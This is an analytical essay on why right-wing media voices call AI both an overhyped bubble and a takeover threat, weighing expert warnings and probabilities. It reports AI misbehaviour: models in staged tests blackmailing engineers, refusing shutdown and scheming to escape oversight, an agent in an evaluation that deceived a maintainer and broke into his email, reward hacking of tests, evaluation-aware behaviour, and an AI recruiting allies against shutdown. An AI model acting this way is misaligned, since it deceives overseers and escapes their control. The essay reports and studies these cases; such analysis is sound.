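Bannon's version of the warning does not describe the danger as developing in stages. A few days after AmFest 2025, a conservative conference, he told Jon Stokes, who wrote Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion*, in an interview that AI was the most important thing happening in the history of Homo sapiens. "We are summoning the demon," he said, a phrase Musk had used about AI in 2014. He also said, "You can't unwind this."

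Bannon thinks the danger starts with men who want power. He asked whether the "tech bros" or the American people were going to run the country. This concern doesn't depend on machines disobeying anyone. A superintelligence that did exactly what its owners told it to do would still leave a handful of executives in charge of everybody else, which Bannon would presumably consider bad enough. He also holds the stronger view that machines themselves could dominate people. He quoted a technology magnate, whom Stokes doesn't name, as expecting AI to make all the decisions in less than ten years and hoping that it would be "good AI".

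Bannon's warning also has a religious basis. He believes that the Holy Spirit makes people in the image of God, and that engineers are now trying to do that work themselves. Rachel Bovard, a conservative activist whom Stokes also interviewed, takes the religious objection further and focuses less on machines taking over. In a 2025 speech she called transhumanism "an existential threat to human dignity" and compared its promises to the serpent's in Eden. She worries that chatbots might corrupt their users or open a door to evil. She doesn't predict extinction, and her objection doesn't depend on AI improving further. She welcomes AI as a tool in medicine and transport.

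The same is true of much of *The AI Apocalypse Is Already Here* (Conti, 2026), which Compact published that July. Conti mentions extinction and wants an end to the pursuit of superintelligence, but he writes mostly about present chatbots, which he thinks have already taken away humanity's standing as the only creatures with language. He complains that AI's critics talk almost entirely about future risks. A safety researcher may read "existential" and "apocalypse" in these magazines as agreement about threats to human survival, but the writers sometimes mean a threat to human dignity, which is a serious but different concern.

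Stokes, who co-founded a company that builds AI writing tools, doesn't believe in superintelligence. He compares the demon talk to boys telling ghost stories around a campfire. He also argues that AI researchers are poorly placed to judge how close they are to superintelligence, because they measure progress by benchmarks and rivalry. Blaze Media thus printed Bannon's warning and a dismissal of it in the same article.

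### Borrowed evidence

Conti writes that to make the case against AI "one need only quote the industry's leaders", and doing so is close to standard practice in this commentary. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who was 27, quit a well-paid job at Anthropic because he believed it was building something that could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Charles (2026) covered the warning on 9 September in *AI Insider Says 'Superintelligence' Could Wipe Out Humanity by 2030*, for the conservative news site Townhall. A week later Nicastro (2026) based a column for The American Conservative, *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?*, on the same resignation.

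Nicastro's column is the better guide because he looked for confirmation. He reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic and has stayed there, said Coxon was correct and put the odds of human extinction above 10%. He adds that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, called for the whole industry to slow down, and he separates the dangers Amodei listed, which were economic disruption, cyber and biological attacks, and loss of control. In November, *‘Superhuman’* (Kresak, 2026), published by WorldNetDaily, another right-wing site, covered a warning from Meta's AI chief against a "handover" of society to machines. The main worry in that article was AI that improves itself without limits.

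All of this evidence is testimony from people who had different things at stake. Coxon gave up a salary to make his point. Altman was celebrating in the remarks Beck quoted, and Andreessen was praising the products, but Beck accepted what both executives said.

Reports of AI misbehavior are more direct evidence. In December 2025 Blaze Media listed models that had blackmailed engineers, refused shutdown commands and schemed to escape oversight, and asked readers to imagine a personal assistant with access to their bank account turning on them. The models did behave this way, but in tests that researchers had set up to see whether they could provoke such behavior. A skeptic could fairly say that the models had done roughly what the staged scenarios encouraged.

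That reply is weaker now. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, recounts an episode that Christiano described in a lecture. During an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, because doing so helped it complete an assigned challenge. To get past a human maintainer, the agent hid what it had done, set up a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the request, and broke into the maintainer's email. Taylor and colleagues confirm that one recent incident of an AI agent misbehaving happened during the institute's own testing. The agent deceived a real person outside the laboratory, which is much closer to what Beck had asked his audience to imagine, although it wasn't trying to take over anything.

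### Christiano's odds

On 9 November 2026 Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, a series hosted by the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, by saying that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. The claim would have suited Beck's program. *Driverless* (Wells 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, under which AI systems would be pursuing goals and making the decisions that people make today, and anyone who tried to stop them, including Donald Trump, would have as little success as a private citizen against the US military. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die. Even if they didn't, he said, humanity would no longer govern itself.

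Unlike Beck, he gives odds. If development goes as fast as possible, he puts the chance of a takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip". He told Patel that the risk for the next year alone was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly more than 10% if developers take no precautions that slow them down. He also saw about a one in three chance of superintelligence within the year at the current pace. If a takeover that soon would require a superintelligence, his figures imply at least roughly a 30% chance that one built in the coming year would take over before the year ends. That risk is appalling, but unlike Beck's black hole, it leaves considerable room for things to go right.

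These numbers are one expert's judgment, not measurements. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano based his short timetable on hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month, and on findings by the evaluator METR about the pace of progress at Anthropic. Christiano had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but spoke as a private citizen, and he wanted the labs to stop improving their training algorithms until they had better security. He and Beck broadly agree on speed, though Christiano counts in months and Beck says "overnight". Both expect AI to improve quickly once it helps to build its successors, and both think that people could lose control along the way.

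### The step the outlets leave out

Neither Beck nor Bannon explains why a machine would have goals that people didn't intend. This is the weakest point in their warnings, because a listener can answer that a calculator is better than people at arithmetic but doesn't seek power over them.

The researchers' reply starts from how companies train these systems. Christiano helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model toward answers that earn high ratings. Hinton and Christiano call it a temporary band-aid, as Field reports, because the model learns to get a high score, which is only a stand-in for what the developers intended. Suppose a company rewards a coding model whenever its program passes a set of tests. The model may learn to write sound programs or to fool the tests. Both earn the same reward, so the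 company may not be able to tell from training alone which the model has learned. Greater intelligence doesn't fix this, since a cleverer model is also better at fooling tests. And a system with almost any unintended goal has a reason to resist shutdown, because it can't reach the goal once it is switched off.

Even people who take the risk seriously disagree about how far this goes. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, describes a pessimistic view in *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety* (2025). On this view, current methods would produce a tangle of strange, alien drives that merely happened to earn rewards during training. He contrasts this with the possibility that the same training makes AI systems fairly human-like by default. If so, they could still have unwanted goals, but those goals might look more like ordinary human failings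 than alien drives.

Stokes's article in Blaze Media comes closest to supplying the missing step. He explains that the companies hire people to rate answers and that a model ends up reflecting those people's preferences. But he treats this as a fight over whose values go in, with young secular engineers choosing for billions of users. Christiano worries that the method may fail to instill anyone's values, conservative or progressive. Replacing the raters with churchgoers would answer Stokes's complaint, but the method could still fail in the way Christiano describes.

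The outlets also say little about why developers can't just test for bad goals and remove them. In another lecture, which Gibbs (2026) covered in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Christiano said that AI systems can recognize a test and already adjust their behavior to suit what they think the evaluator wants. Beck alludes to this problem in his line about models plotting to escape oversight but doesn't explain it.

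The evidence now supports this warning more than it did. Taylor and colleagues state that alignment is not solved, and that developers therefore need monitors that catch an agent before it does harm. The monitor is often a second AI that reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. The institute tracked the properties that make such monitoring possible and found many of them weakening, some faster than it had expected. It had warned in May that the foundations of oversight would probably erode unless someone intervened. Weaker monitoring makes a hostile system harder to catch, but it isn't evidence that any system is hostile.

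Christiano also describes how a takeover might proceed, which Beck and Bannon mostly skip. According to Gibbs, he expects that such a system could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government then tried to shut it down, an ordinary person might be unable to tell whether the AI, the government or a technology company was to blame. This should trouble populists in particular, because their audiences already distrust both Washington and Silicon Valley, usually with some reason, and a system seeking people to resist an emergency shutdown might try to recruit them first.

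### Merging and personhood

Beck adds two fears that Christiano's argument doesn't depend on. One is that people will merge with machines. Beck can point to Altman's 2017 essay "The Merge", which presents merging as a way to keep up with superhuman AI. But a takeover, as Christiano defines it, could happen without anyone accepting a brain implant. The fear of merging is about what human beings might become, so it would remain even if every AI system stayed perfectly obedient.

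The other fear is that AI will acquire legal rights. Beck predicts that companies, and the AI systems themselves, will campaign for AI civil rights, because then "no one can shut it down". He has drafted a constitutional amendment to forbid such rights. A system trying to avoid shutdown would gain a great deal by persuading people that switching it off was wrong, and could recruit the human allies Christiano talks about this way. But a system as powerful as the one Christiano describes wouldn't need a court's permission to keep running. Beck's amendment also expressly leaves companies and the military free to use AI in commerce and defense, where a system without legal rights could still gain control of money and weapons.

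## Whether both claims can be true

Someone can expect AI shares to crash and also fear that AI will one day dominate people, because the first belief is about what investors will earn and the second is about what machines will do. The claims conflict when "AI is hype" means that the machines don't work, or never will, because a takeover needs machines that work extremely well.

Dates matter as well. Glenn Beck talks about upheaval within months or a few years, but a person can give the takeover warning with 2060 in mind, and a claim that rules out the first may have no bearing on the second. Pair by pair, the claims fit together like this:

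| Claim about hype | Takeover by about 2030 | Takeover later than that |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation: AI shares cost far too much and will probably crash | In tension: a crash would cut off money that fast progress needs | Compatible: research can outlast its investors |
| Capability now: AI does much less than its makers say | In tension: there is further to go in the same few years | Compatible: weak systems can lead to strong ones |
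| Capability to come: AI will soon stop improving | Contradictory: today's systems couldn't take over, so better ones have to arrive first | Compatible: a stall can end |
| Fraud: companies knowingly deceive people | Compatible if they lie about money, in tension if they lie about what the machines can do | Compatible: a lie told now is no evidence about the machines of 2060 |
| Superintelligence is impossible | Contradictory, unless something weaker could take over | Contradictory, with the same exception |

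The hardest pair of claims to judge is that AI companies are overpriced and that AI will soon take over. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats the two as incompatible. It argues that if language models, the systems behind chatbots, were a quick path to AGI, AI companies would certainly not be in a bubble, so a bubble would show that the models are not such a path. "Certainly" is too strong, because the same post explains how AI could transform the economy without its makers profiting. Free rival models trail the best ones by a year at most and hold prices down, which could still be true if the product were AGI. Shares would also pay no dividends after a takeover, so an investor who believed Paul Christiano's odds should pay less for them. Some tension remains over funding, since a crash in 2027 would leave less money to build the machines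 that someone fears by 2030.

The claim that AI companies are committing fraud is easier to reconcile with the warning of an AI takeover. Enron falsified its accounts while its pipelines carried real gas, and an AI company could likewise hide its losses and still build something dangerous. But if it had faked what its models could do, the takeover warning would be weaker, because much of the evidence for it comes from the AI companies.

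The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025) describes busts in AI research in the 1970s and 1980s, known as AI winters. The field recovered each time. So someone who thinks current methods are nearly exhausted has good reason to relax about AI in 2030, but much less reason to relax about it in 2060.

Only the claim that superintelligence is impossible conflicts with the warning of an AI takeover no matter when the takeover is predicted to happen. Even then, both could still be true, because a takeover might not require superintelligence. A million copies of a system slightly better than a good engineer, working day and night toward one goal, might be enough. James Rickards can't reconcile the two claims this way, since he denies machines even common sense.

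### Odds that fit together and odds that don't

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A listener thinks there is a 60% chance that AI shares will crash. She puts the chance of superintelligence within ten years at 12% if they do crash, because money will be short, and at 32% if they don't. Her overall chance of superintelligence is then:

- with a crash: 0.60 × 0.12 = 0.072
- without a crash: 0.40 × 0.32 = 0.128
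- in total: 0.072 + 0.128 = 0.20, or 20%

She can say that a crash is likely and that there is a one in five chance of superintelligence within the decade without contradicting herself. She considers a crash with no superintelligence the most likely outcome, at about 53%, and gives only about a 7% chance to both happening. But people can fear a disaster they think is unlikely. If she also believes that a superintelligence would have a 50% chance of taking over, then by her own estimates she faces a 10% chance of a takeover within ten years, and most people wouldn't board an airplane with that risk of disaster.

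She can also use her numbers to work out how to react to news. If the crash comes, she should lower her 20% to 12%. If she became sure that no crash was coming, she should raise it to 32%. Someone who had always treated the bubble and the danger as a single story might wrongly lower the estimate to zero after a crash.

A listener who puts 90% on "superintelligence will never arrive" and 50% on "superintelligence will arrive by 2030" is contradicting himself, whatever he thinks about markets, provided he means the same thing by "superintelligence" both times. The two outcomes can't both happen, so putting 90% on "never" leaves at most 10% for arrival by 2030 or any other date. Two commentators can each hold one of these views, but a single reader can't consistently believe both Rickards's "never" and Beck's "overnight".

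### What crashes leave behind

The gap between 12% and 32% depends on a guess about how badly a crash would slow AI. The dot-com bubble gives some guidance. The Nasdaq index rose fivefold between 1995 and March 2000 and had lost 78% of its value by late 2002, according to Tech Policy Press. That left it about 10% above its 1995 level. The internet kept spreading anyway. A skeptic who correctly called internet shares a bubble in 1999 would still have been badly wrong to conclude that the internet was a fad.

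The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists notes that the railroad and internet bubbles both left behind working infrastructure, which newcomers later used to start businesses. After the dot-com crash, they could buy fiber-optic cable very cheaply, and it lasted for decades.

The comparison with railways partly fails because AI chips lose their value faster than railway track or cable. Mihir Kshirsagar, a technology policy specialist at Princeton, points out in the Bulletin's article that the chips usually lose their economic value within a few years, because better chips replace them and heavy use wears them out. A newcomer who bought three-year-old chips cheaply after a crash would still struggle against large companies that can afford new ones. But a trained model is a file and a training method is an idea, so neither wears out. An AI crash would therefore mostly leave behind knowledge, held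 by whichever companies survived.

Those survivors could be strong. One commenter on the LessWrong post projected, optimistically, that the biggest models of around 2031 would use 200 to 400 times the computing power of the best models of late 2025. The commenter thought a burst bubble might cut that figure by as much as two-thirds, still leaving roughly a hundredfold increase. A company like Google could fund much of this from its ordinary business, and could hire the researchers and buy the half-finished data centers of companies that failed. In *Bubble Politics*, Leicht also expects a bust to drive away shallow investment but not the core spending on AI progress.

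A commenter on Benjamin Todd's newsletter thought a crash might slow AI much more than the dot-com crash slowed the internet. That is plausible, because recent progress in AI has depended on spending that rises every year, whereas the web could spread over cables that were already in the ground. Another reader replied that spending cuts might take a couple of years to have any effect, and that new advances might have attracted new money by then. Nobody knows who is right, but hardly anyone in this argument thinks a crash would stop AI research altogether.

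The cause of the crash also matters. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates six times before the dot-com bust, and rates have no bearing on whether a machine can learn to reason. If AI shares fell for a reason like that, the listener in the example should lower her odds only a little, but if they fell because new models had stopped getting better, she should lower them a lot. Prices can fall while the technology improves, as in the autumn of 2026, when chip stocks fell sharply in the same two months that AI systems were settling old mathematical problems.

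### Yoshua Bengio's two scenarios

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founding researchers of modern AI, holds both worries. In January 2026 he told the Guardian that there was "a clear possibility that we will hit a wall", as quoted by Landymore in *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*. He said that many of the people investing trillions in AI are counting on steady advances, so a problem that researchers couldn't solve quickly could cause a real financial crash. But he called this an unlikely "minority scenario" and said he expected progress to continue.

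AI's progress frightens Bengio. In October 2025 he told the Wall Street Journal that building machines far smarter than people, with their own goals of self-preservation, would be "like creating a competitor to humanity", as Fortune (2025) reported. He made a similar case in slides for the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the European Union's financial system. The length of tasks AI can complete had been doubling about every seven months, and he projected from this trend that AI would reach human level within five years.

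In this account, a crash and an early takeover wouldn't happen together, because a stall in AI progress would cause the crash and postpone the danger, while continued progress would do the reverse. This links the two more closely than the listener does, since she thinks a crash could happen for many reasons, but it is just as coherent. Daniel Horowitz, who writes that a crash is certain, couldn't adopt Bengio's account without also accepting that the danger had receded. Most of a year later, the scenario Bengio thought more likely has happened.

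Landymore also quotes David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia Capital, who wrote that "nothing short of AGI" would justify the spending proposed for the coming decade. If so, anyone who expects AGI soon has one less reason to expect a crash. The technology analyst Benedict Evans disagrees. He compares the spending with the roughly $600 billion that the oil and gas industry spends each year, and he thinks AI could pay for itself by changing advertising, search and software. If Evans is right, share prices are weak evidence of whether AGI is coming.

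### Joe Allen's temple

Probabilities show that the two beliefs can coexist. Some commentators want more than that. They want a reason why hype itself should be dangerous.

Joe Allen suggested a way that both claims could be true in an essay in the autumn of 2024. He was responding to a blog post in which OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, a range Allen found comically wide. Allen proposed looking at the AI industry as an atheist looks at a famous cult. The god may not exist, but the charlatan who preaches it can still take money from believers, stage fake miracles to keep them enthusiastic, and build an enormous temple.

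The temple in this comparison stands for something real. Allen pointed to Microsoft's plan to revive a reactor at Three Mile Island to power its data centers, and to company leaders who want digital assistants that remember everything about their users. He also quoted Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who expected the most powerful computers to end up on army bases behind barbed wire and machine guns. Allen worried most about the industry's power to brainwash people on a huge scale. None of this requires superintelligence. People might defer to a chatbot as the highest authority on many subjects even if it were frequently wrong.

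The argument is sound, and it lets Allen fear the companies while doubting their promises. But it supports only concerns about surveillance, manipulation and waste, which are serious but fall short of catastrophic risk. Allen goes further in The American Spectator's *Techno-Religion Will Snare the Unbeliever* (2024), where he warns of life under a "cyborg theocracy" if these movements win enough converts. People might then lose their freedom to human rulers who believed in machine gods, but no machine would have escaped human control.

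Allen then asked what would happen if the prophecies came true, and imagined an AI that regarded people as fuel. He didn't argue that this would happen, and he warned readers against people who sell either dystopia or utopia. His agnosticism is consistent, but it means that the takeover warning in his essay gets no support from the temple and depends entirely on the possibility that the AI god is real.

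A bigger data center makes powerful AI more likely, because a superintelligence would need exactly that sort of equipment, whereas a bigger temple doesn't make a god any more likely to exist. This flaw in the comparison should worry Allen more than it seems to. A salesman who privately thought superintelligence was nonsense could still raise the money that built it. So hype can contribute to a catastrophic risk, provided that superintelligence is possible.

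### Cal Newport on chasing a fairy tale

The day after several Anthropic employees said publicly that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people, the computer scientist Cal Newport wrote *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He argues that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can build a superintelligence, but that believing they can makes them reckless. People who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race will care less about the damage they cause along the way.

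Newport's example is a series of attacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. By his account, OpenAI took ordinary AI agents, added dangerous features, removed restrictions and ran a large number of them without proper containment, because it badly wanted a good result on a hacking test. He compares this to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto the interstate, hoping one wins a navigation contest before it crashes. He allows that OpenAI's plans to sell shares may have played some part, but thinks the belief in superintelligence explains more.

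Newport expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk", and he wants somebody to intervene on that basis. He therefore reconciles the capability claim with a demand for restraint, but not with the takeover warning. A populist who cites him to show that machines may soon rule humanity has misread him.

The weak point in Newport's argument is his confidence that superintelligence is far off. His earlier essay *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* compares AI safety researchers to someone lecturing a bioethics conference on how to fence in a cloned Tyrannosaurus. The audience would first want to know why the speaker thought anyone could clone one. Newport complains that believers dodge the equivalent question about superintelligence by appealing to self-improving AI, so they don't have to explain how anyone would get started.

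A safety researcher answered him in the comments, agreeing that language models won't lead to superintelligence but suggesting a change to the story. The researcher asked him to imagine that tens of thousands of experts were spending billions of dollars to clone a Tyrannosaurus, that enthusiasts predicted success in five years and skeptics in fifteen, and that some of the field's founders feared it would kill everyone. A talk about fences would then be sensible. The researcher put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at around 50%, and argued that it must be possible because human brains exist and use some method that engineers could eventually copy and speed up. Another reader replied that copying the brain might be so hard that the possibility matters little in practice. Mind reading should be possible by the same reasoning, and nobody is close to it.

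The safety researcher has the stronger argument. Newport's question about cloning was a fair request for a reason to take the prospect seriously, and an even chance over 20 years is a very good reason. Events have also weakened the rest of his essay, where he wrote that the best coding models struggled to produce much beyond basic demonstrations and treated progress as stalling well short of superintelligence. The results that refuted Rickards's claim of a slowdown count against Newport too, though they don't show that superintelligence is near. But if Newport is wrong about what the labs can build, his complaint about their recklessness becomes much more alarming, since the same careless people would be handling far more powerful machines.

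### Careless builders

Steve Bannon's insults point toward that combination. He calls AI executives incompetent and also says that they are summoning a demon. The two claims are compatible because he exempts the executives' own narrow field from the charge of incompetence. They could build a powerful system and fail to make it safe, just as someone who can build a reactor but neglects its cooling system can cause a meltdown.

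So the argument works only if the builders are good at making AI powerful and bad at keeping it under control. In AI, it is fairly easy to have the first skill without the second. One of Bengio's slides reads, "We do not know how to align." Better managers would help, but they would still have no known method of alignment to apply.

Some critics also cite human weakness as a reason not to worry about an AI takeover. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs their argument, which has appeared in looser forms in the press. The critics argue that AI threatens humanity only where people are reckless, ignorant or malicious, and that there are plenty of other reasons to correct those faults. They conclude that society should correct them and needn't spend much on scenarios in which machines take over.

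Swoboda and colleagues identify several problems with this argument. Nobody can tell which faults matter most without studying the scenarios that the argument sets aside. Separate teams might each behave sensibly and still create a danger when somebody combines their results. If that also counts as human weakness, so does every accident with any technology, and the argument no longer offers practical guidance. They add that humanity would probably get only one chance to handle a hostile superintelligence, which leaves little room for learning from mistakes.

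This is the only one of the three ways to join hype to danger that leads directly to catastrophic risk, but whoever uses it must give up the capability claim. Bannon can do that without much trouble, since he mostly attacks the executives' judgment, but Rickards can't. On his account, the builders' carelessness could at most cause accidents from trusting a stupid machine too much. Those accidents could be terrible if the machine had anything to do with nuclear weapons, as he warns, but they wouldn't be a takeover.

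### Believing executives about danger but not about money

Allen cites AI developers' own warnings of extinction as evidence of the danger, but his side also accuses the same people of lying about their finances. This looks like picking whichever quotations are convenient.

It can be reasonable, though. American courts distrust secondhand statements, but they make an exception for some that are so damaging to the speaker that a sensible person would make them only if they believed them. An executive who says that revenue will soar gains if investors believe it. One who says that the product might kill people seems to be inviting lawsuits and regulation. Swoboda and colleagues observe that executives have historically played down the risks of their products, as in the tobacco and energy industries. They also cite a complaint in which whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements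 to stop employees from warning regulators, which is odd conduct for a company that profits from fear. (One of the paper's authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks.)

Executives have made similar admissions about money. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Altman, Jeff Bezos and Google's Sundar Pichai had all acknowledged an AI bubble by the end of 2025. A populist who trusts executives only when they speak against their own interest could quote them to argue both that AI is hype and that it is a threat.

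Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, thinks that warnings about a technology's dangers aren't against its sellers' interest. In 2021 he coined the word "criti-hype", which *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (Sharma, 2024) defines as criticism that both needs and feeds the hype around the technology it attacks. A critic who warns that a product is all-powerful repeats the seller's best sales pitch. Vice summarized the idea by saying that people tell you about doom "when they're selling something".

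Sharma gives an example of the damage this can do. Senator Jeff Merkley worried that emotion-recognition software would let governments pick out dissidents in a crowd with great accuracy. But scientists have repeatedly rejected the theory behind such software, that faces display inner feelings in a uniform way. A ban on using it at protests would leave companies free to use it on job applicants, who would suffer because it doesn't work, and buyers would have heard from the senator that the software is accurate.

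Vinsel applied the same reasoning to chatbots in 2023, in *Don’t Get Distracted by the Hype Around Generative AI*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. He put Altman's boasts beside the Future of Life Institute's open letter, which called for a six-month halt to training the most powerful systems, and described the two sides as "united in promoting feverish visions of the future". O'Sullivan (2025) adds a motive in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*. He writes that the loudest prophets of superintelligence are the people building it, and that by warning of catastrophe they make themselves look like the only guardians who can prevent it, a job that requires a lot of capital and very little regulation. The LessWrong post more bluntly accuses OpenAI of using the supposed risk to pump up its valuation.

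Defenders of the warnings have answered with mixed success. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) responds to the charge that Elon Musk raised the alarm to increase sales by pointing out that he gave $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before anyone made that accusation. The donation shows that Musk was probably sincere at the time, but his later warnings could still have helped his companies. Swoboda and colleagues reply more convincingly that there is no evidence that talk of extinction attracted the investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT impressed people, which attracted investors and alarmed others.

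Even where Vinsel is right about motives, his objection doesn't show whether a warning is true. It works best against products that don't work, like Sharma's emotion detectors, because there the critic's fear rests on a false claim. It weakens as products improve. In 2023 Vinsel could fairly mock people who thought ChatGPT was nearly AGI, but by late 2026 similar claims were much harder to mock.

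Populists need a way to tell an admission that hurts the speaker from a sales pitch. Vague talk of godlike machines does an executive no harm and may lift the share price. Altman's cheerful announcement that humanity was in the singularity is an example, although Beck treated it as a confession. A call for the whole industry to slow down involves some sacrifice, but the least for the leading company, which would keep its lead. An executive gives up more by supporting a rule that would bind their own company, or by admitting a specific failure in a product it is trying to sell. Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic over his warning, gave up more than any of the executives. That is good evidence that he was sincere, but he could still be wrong about the end of the decade.

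## Why one outlet carries both claims

Few commentators have to reconcile the two claims, because few make both. Most of the apparent contradictions belong to outlets, which publish many people at once. The main statements so far sort out like this:

| Outlet | Speaker | Date | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blaze Media | Glenn Beck, host | 12 July 2025 | Takeover warning: superintelligence may come "overnight" and make people obsolete |
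| Blaze Media | Max Tegmark, guest | Second half of 2025 | Takeover warning |
| Blaze Media | Daniel Horowitz, columnist | November 2025 | Valuation and fraud |
| Blaze Media | Jon Stokes, contributor | After AmFest 2025 | Talk of superintelligence is a ghost story |
| Blaze Media | Beck | 2 June 2026 | AGI is already here |
| Blaze Media | Horowitz | June 2026 | Fraud: the industry knows it is a "Ponzi scheme" |
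| *War Room* | Steve Bannon, host | June 2025 | AI "must be stopped" |
| *War Room* | Tegmark, with Joe Allen | 22 October 2025 | Takeover warning |
| *War Room* | Bannon | 6 November 2025 | Valuation, loosely: a "storm warning" |
| Speech in Washington | Bannon | 15 September 2026 | A "bottomless pit abyss", and bailouts |
| His own investor column | James Rickards | July 2025 | Valuation and capability: superintelligence will never arrive |

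Bannon is the only person in the table who makes both claims, and his versions of them are compatible. In these statements, Beck never calls AI a bubble and Horowitz never warns of a takeover. The direct contradictions are between different people whom *War Room* has promoted. Tegmark fears that a superintelligence will enslave humanity, while Rickards says that no such machine will ever exist.

Opinion pages exist partly to print people who disagree, so an outlet that carries both claims doesn't have to drop one, as a person who believed both would. A fairer complaint is that the audience may never hear about the disagreement. Stokes did tell Blaze Media's readers about it, by quoting Bannon on the demon and then explaining his own doubts. But someone who reads only Horowitz may not know that the company's co-founder thinks AGI has arrived.

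### Hosts, guests and columnists

A division of labor among commentators explains most of what Blaze Media publishes on AI. Beck makes sweeping predictions on air, while Horowitz writes about debt and subsidies. In a 2026 essay for The Blaze, James Poulos, the company's editor at large, called AI "the perfect scapegoat" for a decline that started long before it and suggested that the country may now have to rely on AI more than it would like. Including Stokes's, Blaze Media carries at least four positions.

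The two claims sometimes conflict on a practical question, such as data centers. On 5 June 2026 Beck told his listeners, "If you are just against the data centers, I can't help you." The line appears in Media Matters' *Right-wing media figures are split on AI and data centers*, a list of dated quotations that the progressive watchdog published that July. In the same month Horowitz was calling the investment boom a Ponzi scheme.

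The list shows the same thing within single programs. On the *PBD Podcast* of 11 May, one co-host said that data centers "deserve the rap they're getting", and another said that neighbors bothered by the noise "might have to put on some earmuffs". Three days earlier, on *All-In*, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya had said there was no evidence that AI had raised the profit margins of America's largest companies. Six months before that, OPB reported, David Sacks had called the spending a super-cycle on *All-In*, which is also his podcast. *All-In* is not a populist show, but a show with several hosts probably benefits when they argue, whatever its politics.

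Media Matters chose its quotations to illustrate a split, so they don't show how common the split is. A division of labor among commentators doesn't explain Bannon, who makes both claims himself. It also doesn't explain why these outlets give so much space to two kinds of bad news, when they could have paired warnings of a bubble with optimistic columns about AI in medicine.

### Gold after the warning

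On 22 October 2025 *War Room* went from Tegmark's warning about superintelligence to an advertisement for gold and a plug for Rickards's financial research. People tend to buy gold when they expect shares, banks or the dollar to fail, so predictions of a crash have a commercial use on the program. A listener who believes them is a better prospect for a gold dealer and for anyone selling research on how to survive a crash.

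The takeover warning gives listeners much less reason to buy gold, since gold is no protection against a superintelligence. The plug even worked against the interview, because a listener who looked up Rickards could have found him arguing that the danger Tegmark described was impossible.

Somebody gains if listeners expect a crash, but the running order of a broadcast can't show whether that is why Bannon talks about one. Gold dealers may have picked the show because its audience already feared a crash, in which case the message attracted the advertising. It would be better evidence if, for example, talk of a bubble grew when a gold dealer started advertising and faded when it left. A comparison with similar shows that don't carry gold advertisements would also help. Without such evidence, the accusation that Bannon predicts crashes to sell gold is about as well supported as Horowitz's accusation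 that AI executives know their business is a Ponzi scheme.

Blaze Media also raises money from its readers. Horowitz's November column closes with a request for tips to keep the site free of advertisers and "big tech censorship". This gives the outlet some reason to keep its readers angry at technology companies, and both the claim that AI is hype and the claim that it is a threat feed that anger.

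Research on cable news offers limited support for the idea that anger is profitable. CU Boulder's *Selling anger* (2025) describes a study that found Fox News covered Democrats 60% of the time in 2024, while MSNBC did the reverse. One of the researchers suspects that networks learned from social media that anger increases engagement, but the study didn't test what caused the pattern. Even if he is right, the theory applies as much to stories about immigration and crime, so it wouldn't explain why an outlet favors these two claims about AI.

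### The same executives in both stories

Horowitz writes that the elites who inflated the market are preparing to "dump the risk on taxpayers" and will call the rescue "national security". Bannon accuses much the same people of building something that could end human control. To an audience that already distrusts Sam Altman, the charges of fraud and recklessness seem to support each other, and few listeners will ask how they fit together.

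Several of the quotations that Media Matters collected combine the two claims. On 14 May 2026 *War Room* played a video in which the influencer Mike Cernovich said that data centers would support "cradle to the grave surveillance" and that technology companies were borrowing populist language to keep "profiteering". Bannon called it "100% correct". In April the activist Terry Schilling had told the program that AI wants to "subjugate us and colonize all of rural America". By this he meant higher electricity and water bills and cheaper land. These are real grievances, but AI can cause them without escaping human control.

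The Italian novelist Umberto Eco (1995) gives a less flattering account of this rhetoric in *Ur-Fascism*, an essay on the habits of mind he thought fascist movements share. As a schoolboy under Mussolini, he was taught that the English ate five meals a day, unlike the poor but sober Italians. Eco argued that followers had to feel humiliated by the enemy's wealth and also believe they could beat him. Speakers therefore kept shifting their emphasis, and the enemies became "at the same time too strong and too weak". Commentary that describes the AI industry as both about to go bankrupt and about to rule the world seems to fit this pattern.

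Eco's remark doesn't apply here, because a financially weak company can still build a dangerous machine. It would apply if someone said that chatbots can't reason and will also outwit everybody, but nobody in the table says that. Bannon comes closest when he calls the executives "boy geniuses" who have accomplished nothing and may end up running the country. Even those two claims are compatible, since rich men don't need much competence to gain power over other people.

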